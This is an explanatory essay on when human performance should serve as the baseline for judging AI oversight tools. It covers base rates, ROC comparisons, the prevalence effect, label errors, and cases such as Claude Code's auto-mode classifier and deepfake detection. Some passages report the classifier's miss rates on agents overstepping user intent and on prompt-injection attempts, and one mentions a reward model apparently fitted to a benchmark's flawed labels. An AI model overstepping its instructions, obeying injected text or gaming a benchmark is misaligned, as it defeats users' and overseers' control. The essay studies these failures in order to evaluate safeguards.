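# When human judgment should be the baseline for evaluating AI oversight tools

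## What is an oversight tool compared with, and why with people?

An AI oversight tool is software that inspects content, decisions or the behaviour of another AI system and flags what looks wrong. Online platforms use such tools to find fraud and abuse, and hospitals use them to mark suspicious spots on scans. People who build or buy one usually judge whether it is good enough by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same items. This is sometimes the right comparison, but it can also set far too low a standard or have little to do with the decision being made.

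Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user to approve commands and file changes. In "auto mode", a classifier handles the approvals instead. This is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

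Whether Claude Code's auto mode is an improvement depends mostly on what or whom it is compared with. Anthropic's March article reported that the tool's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate. Anthropic described the tool as a substantial improvement for users who had switched approvals off altogether, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request with care. Most users probably belong to neither group, and in August the company published a measurement for people who mostly click "approve". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

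### Three roles for human judgment

Human judgment can supply the answer key, the labels an evaluator uses to score both people and tools. It can also be the standard of comparison, the score a tool has to match or beat. And it can be part of the deployed system, when a person reads the tool's flags and decides what to do about them. Arguments about whether a tool is "as good as a human" often go wrong because one person is thinking of the answer key and another of the standard of comparison.

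Medical regulators have separate names for these roles. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Its "reference standard" is the truth about each patient. The "control arm" is usually a clinician who reads the images without the software, and the arm under test is a clinician who reads them with it. Radiologists can fill all three roles in a single study if a panel of them also supplies the reference standard. The tool can then never score better than the panel, because every disagreement with the panel counts as the tool's mistake, even when the panel is wrong.

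Ordinary people's answers can differ widely from an answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared people's responses with the official labels of nine common AI benchmarks and found that they agreed on 69.7% of trials on average. Software that imitated those participants perfectly would score about 70% on tests meant to measure how human-like it is.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding roles that people inside a deployed system might play. They can take over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. They can detect its errors and override them. Or they can judge when to rely on it well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means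 to do it. A promise that "a human reviews every flag" describes how a system works, but someone still has to measure how well it works.

### The basic measures

Two rates describe any checker that answers yes or no. The true positive rate (sensitivity, in medicine) is the share of bad items it flags. The false positive rate (one minus specificity, in medicine) is the share of good items it flags.

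Many tools give each item a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also raises more false alarms. Auto mode has the same tradeoff, although it uses two passes instead of one adjustable threshold. The first pass, a quick filter told to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

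Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that the checker scores a random bad item above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing two scoring systems, but a deployed tool uses one threshold, and two tools with equal AUCs can perform very differently at that threshold. The FDA recommends reporting a summary of the whole curve together with sensitivity and specificity at the point where a clinician would act. It also recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from clinicians' explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient, rather than from ratings on a scale.

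None of these measures says how often a flag is right. That depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad. Take 10,000 items of which 50 are bad, a base rate of 0.5%, and a tool with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 45 of the 50 bad items. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 good ones, which is 199. Of its 244 flags, 45 are right, or about 18%. In general, with true positive rate $T$, false positive rate $F$ and base rate $b$:

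$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{T\,b}{T\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

On a test set in which half the items are bad, 98% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Researchers often raise the share of bad items in test sets because a study of a rare disease, for example, would otherwise need a very large number of patients. A figure like 98% can therefore be accurate and still mislead a buyer.

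Overall accuracy is even less useful here. The tool in the example classifies about 98% of the 10,000 items correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.5% correctly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

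Now suppose a person checks the same 10,000 items, catches 30 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flags 50 good ones (these numbers are invented). The tool catches 15 more bad items and raises 149 more false alarms, about ten for each extra catch. Whether that makes it "better than human" depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In auto mode a false alarm usually means one retry, since the agent tends to find another way to do the job, and ten retries per extra catch would be a small burden. In cancer screening a false alarm can mean a frightened patient and a biopsy. One way to make the comparison cleaner is to set the tool's threshold so that its false positive rate equals the person's, and then compare how many bad items each catches.

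### Five possible standards

Human judgment is one of several standards an oversight tool can be compared with. Auto mode is unusual because its maker has published material relevant to nearly all of them. Two rows of the table concern prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent.

| Standard | What the comparison settles | Auto mode against it |
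|---|---|---|
| The present human process | Whether switching makes things better or worse | Stopped 89% of planted commands; testers stopped 13.6% |
| The best available people | Whether the tool loses accuracy that experts would supply | No measured figure; Anthropic still advises personal review of high-stakes changes |
| A fixed risk target | Whether the risk that remains is tolerable | No stated target |
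| The best rival tool | Which product to choose | None of 720 injection attempts succeeded; 5.83% did against a model running in OpenAI's Codex with its automatic reviewer |
| No checking at all | Whether the tool does anything useful | 0.09% of injection attempts succeeded on average with the checks off |

The last row shows that the comparison with the rival reflects differences between the models as well as between the oversight tools. With no checks running, the injection attempts almost always failed against Anthropic's models, so auto mode had very little left to stop. The model in Codex was far more vulnerable. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attempts succeeded, and the reviewer brought that down to 5.83%. Claude Code did better as a complete product, which is the comparison a user choosing a product needs. An engineer choosing a monitor needs to know how many attacks the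 oversight tool itself stopped, and Codex's reviewer stopped more.

Evaluators turn to human baselines partly because no one has given them a fixed target. A fixed target is appealing because it doesn't depend on how well anyone else performs. Aviation has one, a failure probability of one in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and reports that no major jurisdiction has yet done so. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number.

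The same thing happens in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that without a stable answer key the argument reduces to "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is often a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. Any flaws in the baseline therefore carry over to the argument.

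Evaluators can also easily switch from one standard to another. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares its moderation systems with its most experienced reviewers, and that it deploys them once they consistently outperform its current methods. These standards differ, because a system could outperform the average contract moderator but not the most experienced reviewers. The document doesn't say what Meta would do in that case.

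### Replacing, assisting and adding

The standard depends mainly on what the tool will change. If it replaces people, the natural comparison is the existing process as it really runs, with time pressure, tired staff and second checks. Meta's plan is at least partly a replacement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company will cut back on the outside vendors that supply human moderators. In a hospital example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a melanoma detector that takes over yearly check-ups from dermatologists would have to outperform the dermatologists. If the same detector only complements visits to a general practitioner, for people who would otherwise see no specialist, a lower standard may be enough.

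If the tool assists a person who still makes the decision, the comparison should be with the person alone or the tool alone, whichever performs better. This is stricter than the usual control arm. The FDA generally recommends comparing clinicians who use the software with clinicians who don't, or, for software that serves as a second reader, with two clinicians. It treats the software's standalone performance as a separate assessment. This is a sensible way to test whether a device helps its user. But suppose a doctor alone finds 70% of tumours, the software alone finds 90%, and the doctor with the software finds 80%, all at the same false positive rate. The software helps the doctor, but together they still find fewer tumours than the software would alone. There may be good legal or ethical reasons to keep the doctor in charge anyway, and the stricter comparison shows that doing so would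 mean missing an additional one in ten tumours.

Sometimes a tool adds a check where there was none. Meta reports that one of its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. With no human process to match, the tool only has to be better than no checking at all, after accounting for the harm from its false alarms. That standard is easy to meet, so evaluators should also ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, especially because a new check can change how much risk people take. Anthropic, for example, presents being able to leave the agent working alone for hours as an advantage of auto mode. Each action is then safer than an unchecked one, but there may be many more actions that no person sees.

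One tool can belong to two of these classes at once. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Auto mode would add a check for users in those sessions, but it replaces one for users who had been approving actions by hand, so the two groups need separate comparisons.

### The argument over human parity

The fullest public debate over holding machines to a human standard is about self-driving cars, and most of the reasoning also applies to oversight tools. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes setting the standard at exactly that level.

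The best argument for parity with people is that they are the real alternative. If a self-driving vehicle stays off the road, a human drives instead, so a rule that demands much better than human performance can delay an improvement. The Department for Transport warns that a higher standard would delay deployment and its safety benefits. Some respondents to its call for evidence said that a human standard is unambitious, given what the vehicles can do. Both can be right, because it is reasonable to permit vehicles that are no worse than current drivers while expecting engineers to aim higher. The argument applies only where people would otherwise do the job.

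Parity may also be harder to understand than it is supposed to be, judging by the British experience with self-driving vehicles. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that earlier consultation and research had found the benchmark poorly understood and not clearly defined. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier proposed three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat. Everyone they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The department's solution is to describe a good driver by behaviour that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards. The equivalent for an oversight tool is to state which people set the baseline and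 under what conditions they worked.

Legitimacy is another reason to compare oversight tools with people. Societies already let fallible people drive, diagnose and moderate, so accepting a machine that errs no more often requires no new tolerance of risk. When an earlier British government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In later workshops, people accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. People seem willing to accept a machine that performs as well as a good human, but a study that measures typical humans doesn't show that a machine meets that standard.

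Matching human performance may be too low a standard, because people may be bad at the task. Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, a rate that a mediocre classifier could beat. Comparison with a weak baseline can still settle whether to replace the present process, and here it does. It can't settle whether the result is safe, because the classifier still let through 11% of the same commands. People may also perform poorly because of how they are asked to work. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. These rates don't directly measure accuracy, but they suggest that the same people look harder at some kinds of request than at others. Redesigning the human check might therefore be an alternative to replacing it.

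The hardest objection to answer seems to be that parity on average can hide new kinds of failure. Suppose there are 50 bad items, 40 of a familiar kind and 10 of a new kind. People catch 80% of each kind, while a tool catches all the familiar ones and none of the new ones. Both catch 40 of the 50, but an attacker who learns what the tool misses can get everything through. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, add that society has built its safeguards around human error. Casinos, for instance, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, but rotation doesn't help with software that fails in some other way. The accident-prevention charity RoSPA raised a related worry about vehicles, that aggregate comparisons can mask how human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

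People also judge an AI's failures more harshly when they are unlike human ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that detects people. Their ratings dropped by 28.8 points when it missed people whom a human might also have missed, and by a further 12.3 points when it missed people whom a human would hardly ever miss.

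The usual reply is to keep the average and also report results by type of item. This helps less with failures that nobody has thought to list. A better reply, at least when a tool assists people, is that unfamiliar errors are not always a drawback. An error no person would make creates a new weakness if the tool replaces people, but a person who still checks the same items may well catch it. The overlap between human and machine errors can therefore matter as much as either error rate.

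### Where the evidence comes from

Deepfake detection, radiology and scalable oversight are especially informative here. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that pass for real. Researchers often know which items are fake because they made the fakes themselves, so they can show the same items to ordinary people and to software and score both against known answers. Radiology has professional readers, diseases about as rare as the 50 items in 10,000, biopsies and follow-up that settle many cases, and trials on real patients in which software took over part of the reading or helped with it. Scalable oversight researchers study how AI can help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Unaided people may do little better than guess on such work, in which case a tool that only matched them would be worthless.

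## Which people set the baseline, and under what conditions?

People's scores depend heavily on how an evaluator runs the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for questions about images. In the main study, 100 people answered questions from ten published AI benchmarks. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. People got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% right when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Thirteen of the 20 AI models in the study beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six of those thirteen also beat the people who could take their time. Whether the other seven counted as "better than human" therefore depended on the viewing conditions, which most benchmark papers don't report.

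Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. They found that 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people produced it, and only one mentioned a time limit. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at a wider range of tests. They drew partly on measurement theory to develop a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then used it to review 115 baselines in evaluations of large general-purpose AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how people and AI differ. The plain-language summary of *Position* lists too few people and tasks that differ between the people and the AI as common faults.

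*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, says developers should disclose how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. The same list would suit oversight tools with two additions: what the participants knew about the kind of fault they were looking for, and how often such faults came up.

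### Time, tools and information

Human accuracy on the same items can vary widely with how they are presented. The paper behind V\*, a benchmark about fine detail in large images, reported human accuracy of 98.95%. On a sample of its items, Kang and colleagues measured no more than 61%, even after cutting every question to two options. The likely reason is that small details are impossible to make out when a large image has to fit a fixed space on a screen. People who could zoom in would presumably do much better. Accuracy also depended on the answer format, falling by 16 to 21 points when the researchers restored the original options, up to five per question.

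They recommend showing people the question first, setting no time limit, and using the same items, options and scoring as for the model. For an oversight tool, this is the right design for finding out whether the tool or the person judges better. Suppose a monitor reads an AI agent's full log while a human reviewer sees only the latest command. If the monitor does better, that may be only because it has more information, which the evaluator can test by giving both the full log. But an organisation deciding whether to replace its reviewers needs to know how well they do with only the latest command and the thirty seconds they actually get.

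Effort is harder to control. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues) tested how well super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, could tell AI-generated faces from real ones. They beat a typical sample by 15%, but beat a group of motivated, higher-performing participants by only 7%. That second group differed from the typical sample in ability as well as motivation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of effort. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared paid online participants with unpaid volunteers from a research database. The paid group answered faster, but the two groups were equally bad at the task.

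### Lay people, experienced people and trained people

Human performance can range from guessing to near perfect, depending on expertise. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers $2 per article to decide whether a person or an AI had written it. Half of the 60 articles in the first batch were AI-written. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to chance. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones.

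The researchers identified the first of these experts after seeing the results, because one of their original five annotators, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well, which is better evidence that experience matters. Asking people how confident they were would not have identified the experts, who rated their confidence at 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the non-experts.

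Expertise can also go out of date. One of the five caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers told o1-pro how to hide the usual signs of AI writing. This person treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. A human baseline for a detection task therefore needs a date and a description of the fakes, as does a software detector's score.

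Training raises the baseline too, at least for some fakes. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to attend to their overall impression of a face. The training covered six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, and less memorable. Every participant improved on faces not used in the training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. It can't have started much above 50%, so participants were probably doing no better than guessing before the training. A control study ruled out practice alone as the explanation, and a Canadian team replicated the result online.

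Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) acknowledges the main limit, which is that all the fakes came from StyleGAN, one family of image generators. The researchers have not yet established whether the skill carries over to other generators or how long it lasts. Earlier courses taught people to look for glitches such as misshapen ears. Macdonald (2026) points out in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that a software update can make those clues disappear.

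Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute course of the older kind, which covered visible glitches and included some feedback. Untrained ordinary viewers spotted 31% of AI faces, and a separate group who took the course spotted 51%, but the trained group was also readier to call any face fake. After accounting for false alarms, the untrained group did worse than chance and the trained group did about as well as chance. An evaluator who reported only the true positive rate would have credited the trained viewers with a skill they didn't have. Super-recognisers spotted 41% of AI faces without training and 64% with it, and the trained ones did better than chance.

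### One person, the best person or a vote

Russell and colleagues' five experts each judged 300 articles across five experiments, and their results contain several "human levels". The weakest expert got 79% right, the average was 91%, and the best got 96%. The majority vote of all five was wrong on one article. GPTZero, a commercial detector, got about 92% right, better than the average expert but worse than the best.

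Voting helps because it can outvote individual mistakes. Suppose three people each judge an item correctly with probability $p = 0.7$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So three people who are each 70% accurate reach 78.4% by voting, and five would reach 83.7%.

In practice, mistakes are rarely independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of items and 40% of the time on the rest. Each is still 70% accurate overall. By the same formula, the vote is right on 97.2% of the easier items and 35.2% of the harder ones, or 72.4% overall. Most of the gain from voting disappears, and on the harder items the vote is less accurate than one person. If all three people always give the same answer, voting doesn't improve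 accuracy.

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, people judged three times whether two photographs showed the same person. Combining one person's repeated answers raised accuracy by 2.6% relative to a single attempt, while combining answers from different people raised it by 8.1%, presumably because the same person repeats many of the same mistakes. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, likewise found little benefit from averaging a person's own answers and more from averaging across people. However, Gray and colleagues note that another study found crowds of typical viewers had no advantage at detecting AI faces. Their own data suggest this is because voting amplifies individuals' tendencies, including a tendency to mistake AI faces for real ones. If each viewer spots an AI face 31% of the time, a majority vote of three independent viewers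 spots it only 23% of the time.

Russell and colleagues' panel did so well partly because its members looked for different things. One noticed that people in AI articles were often named Emily or Sarah, another checked how the article flowed, and a third checked whether the quotations sounded natural. If the members' mistakes were independent, their individual error rates would imply that the panel's vote would be wrong one or two times in 300, and it was wrong once.

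A vote of experts is a fair baseline for an oversight tool if an organisation could assemble such a panel for each decision. That may be possible for a plagiarism hearing, but not for a forum with millions of posts, where the alternative to the tool is one hurried moderator or nobody. The best individual is a riskier baseline, because someone who comes top in a small group has usually had some luck as well as skill and would probably score lower on a fresh set of items.

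### Knowing what to look for

Most experimenters tell people that some of the items are fake, a hint people usually don't get outside the laboratory. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) showed 2,016 Americans two ten-second clips on the pretext of a survey about communication styles. After the clips, they explained what deepfakes are and asked whether each clip was real. People were right 51% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, with videos from the same collection, people who knew they were looking for deepfakes scored 66%.

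The 15-point difference can't confidently be attributed to the warning, because the two experiments differed in several other ways, any of which could account for some of the gap. Groh's participants had chosen to visit a public website about spotting deepfakes, and the analysis kept only people who had judged at least ten pairs of videos. They could also compare a real video with a fake. Lovato's participants came from a survey panel and judged two clips from memory.

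In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 1,100 people in Britain to groups. Without any warning, one group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four of these and a high-quality deepfake. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion. A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and nothing else, barely more than the 20% expected from picking one clip at random. The experiment shows that people who aren't looking for a good fake may not notice it. However, it used only one deepfake, and it can't establish exactly how much a warning helps because the warned group answered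 a different question.

Which of these groups should set the baseline depends on whom the tool replaces or assists. A tool that labels videos in a social media feed adds a check for people who are scrolling, so unwarned viewers are the natural comparison. A tool that replaces professional moderators should be compared with people who know what they are looking for.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Targets are often rare in real searches. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas a standard laboratory search task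 has a target in half of its trials.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. At that rate, only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

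The usual explanation is that people shift their threshold. When almost everything is harmless, they stop searching sooner and treat ambiguous items as harmless. That should also produce fewer false alarms. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, a reasonable but inconclusive argument.

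A test set in which half the items are bad therefore inflates people's true positive rate. Software that scores each item separately doesn't have this problem, since its threshold stays where the engineer set it. A tool that caught 80% of the cancers in that study in either setting would lose to the radiologists in the laboratory, where they caught 88%, and beat them in the clinic, where they caught 70%. The realistic remedy is to hide known cases in the ordinary workload and count how many are flagged, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest it as a routine form of quality control, and it would work equally well for content moderators or for people who approve an AI agent's actions.

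The effect itself is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions seven manipulations, including pairing people up and forcing them to slow down. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

### Comparing a person's point with a tool's curve

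A person's yes-or-no answers give one false positive rate and one detection rate, while a tool's scores can give a different pair at each threshold. Comparing the person with the tool at its best-looking threshold would be unfair, so the evaluator should first match their false positive rates. If both wrongly flag 5% of good items, and the person catches 70% of bad ones while the tool catches 78%, the tool is better at that false positive rate. A person with a lower false positive rate needs a separate comparison at that rate.

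Averaging several people's rates before comparing them with a tool puts the people at a disadvantage. Suppose a cautious reader catches 60% of bad items with a 2% false positive rate, and an eager reader catches 96% with a 30% false positive rate. On average they catch 78% with a 16% false positive rate. Suppose also that a tool's ROC curve passes through both readers' points. Because the curve bows above the straight line between those points, the tool might catch 90% at a 16% false positive rate. It would then appear to beat the average reader by 12 points, even though it only matches each reader at that reader's own false positive rate.

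*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that this mistake is common in medicine, citing a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with clinicians used such averages or measures derived from them. The paper proposes a method from meta-analysis, where statisticians have long combined the results of many diagnostic tests. The method fits one summary curve through all the readers' points, assuming that a reader who catches more also tends to raise more false alarms. This gives an AUC for people that an evaluator can compare with the tool's.

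The correction can change whether the AI appears to outperform people. In a skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, the average dermatologist's point fell below the AI's curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed the study using points they read off the published graph, and found an AUC of 0.97 for the dermatologists and 0.94 for the AI. They also reanalysed CheXNet, a system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays whose developers had reported that it significantly outperformed radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.77 and the radiologists' was 0.73, but with only four radiologists, the plausible range for the human figure was 0.66 to 0.83. Standard calculations often account for the limited number of cases but not for the limited number of human readers.

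Another way to get a curve from people is to ask for ratings instead of decisions. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses mammograms that radiologists had scored on a fine scale, and the scores give a fairly complete human curve with an AUC of 0.934. But many jobs require a yes or no. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that a 100-point scale for lung nodules doesn't reproduce clinical practice, since radiologists ordinarily report nodules as present or absent.

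Matching false positive rates is hardest when people raise very few false alarms. The expert panel in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged none of 150 human-written articles. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which would mean about 200 false alarms in 10,000 human-written articles. An evaluator who wants to match a tool's false positive rate to that of careful people therefore needs far more items that should not be flagged than a small balanced test set provides.

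## Can human judgment serve as the answer key?

Russell and colleagues knew whether a person or an AI had written each article in their experiments, so they could tell when an expert was wrong. Evaluators often lack such a record and use people's labels as the answer key instead. Whether this works depends on whether anything other than people's opinions could make an answer right or wrong.

### Questions of judgment and questions of fact

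Whether a reply offends its audience depends on how the audience reacts. If most of them take offence, no further fact could show that they were mistaken. Whether a user wanted an AI agent to delete a folder likewise depends on the user's wishes. But a thousand people can agree that a video is real and all be wrong, because the answer depends on how someone made it. They can also all be wrong about whether a program contains a bug.

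Even when a question is a matter of judgment, the answer key should come from the right people. A hired labeller who reads a transcript to decide whether the user wanted a folder deleted is guessing, and the user could correct the guess. The right people may also disagree. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to treating all variation between labellers as noise, since some of it reflects real disagreement or several plausible answers. If a reply offends a fifth of its audience, labelling it only "not offensive" omits the minority's reaction, which may be what a moderator most needs to know.

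Many questions that oversight tools have to answer combine fact and judgment. For example, whether an answer about making a poison is harmful depends on the factual question of whether its instructions would work and on a judgment about whether the risk outweighs the value to students. An evaluator can ask chemists the first question and the people responsible for the policy the second, which is better than asking one group of labellers for a single verdict.

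"Misleading" raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide how much exaggeration is acceptable. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared AI judges with two people who labelled whether claims were supported. The labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched one person's on 94.1% of claims and the other's on 82.4%. The two people labelled different claims, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second person accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Without a set standard for overstatement, it is hard to say whether GPT-5.2 or the person was wrong about those claims.

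Whether someone breached a written policy looks more like a question of fact, since the rule and the case often determine the answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks of this kind and found that the answer keys were inconsistent with the written rules. In a tax benchmark, the instructions say to enter zero when a certain subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the key skipped this step. In one case, the key gave a refund of $387 where the instructions lead to a payment of $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of 300 answers.

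Another benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, contains 279 groups of records in which the policy and the case are identical but the labels conflict. On one version of its test set, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. Xiao and Cai don't count these as 61 proven errors, because the case summaries may have left out details that distinguished the original cases. If so, no labeller could determine the right answers from the summaries alone.

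### What a flawed key does to scores

Suppose a tool is right with probability $a$, the key is wrong with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent. On yes-or-no items, the tool matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.10$, this is $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. The tool is more accurate than the labellers, who are right 90% of the time, but its score of 86% makes it look worse. A second tool that gave the same answers as the labellers, mistakes included, would score 100% while being right 90% of the time. An evaluator who trusted the scores would rate the second tool 14 points higher, even though it is less accurate.

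Independent errors in the key also shrink the differences between tools' scores. The formula is equivalent to $e + (1-2e)a$, so with a 10% error rate each point of real accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. An evaluator who knew $e$ could calculate $a$ from the score, but only if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because an item that confuses the labellers may well confuse the tool.

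Small labelling error rates distort measurements more when bad items are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 items are bad, and the labellers catch all 50 but also mark 1% of the good items as bad. The answer key then lists about 150 bad items, of which about 100 are good. A perfect tool would flag only the 50 bad items, so its measured true positive rate would be about 33%.

Published answer keys contain plenty of errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting them left the overall rankings of models unchanged but shifted the order on the mislabelled images, where the image classifier NASNet beat ResNet-18 under the original labels and lost to it under the corrected ones. Errors can be far more common in benchmarks that researchers build from difficult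 items, because a wrong label makes an easy item look difficult. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about 36% of the images in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, have no correct label. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of apparent errors were on images that the paper's audit had flagged as mislabelled.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The two scores cover different sets of questions because the physicists dropped 86 of the original 202. For this benchmark, they reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes.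 *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, acknowledges the same gap in its own audit, which couldn't detect faults in items on which all the strongest models had been marked correct.

A tool that copies the key's mistakes would benefit from those unexamined passes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a likely example among reward models, which score other models' answers. On items the audit had identified as mislabelled, one reward model agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The paper suggests that the model had seen the test data in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

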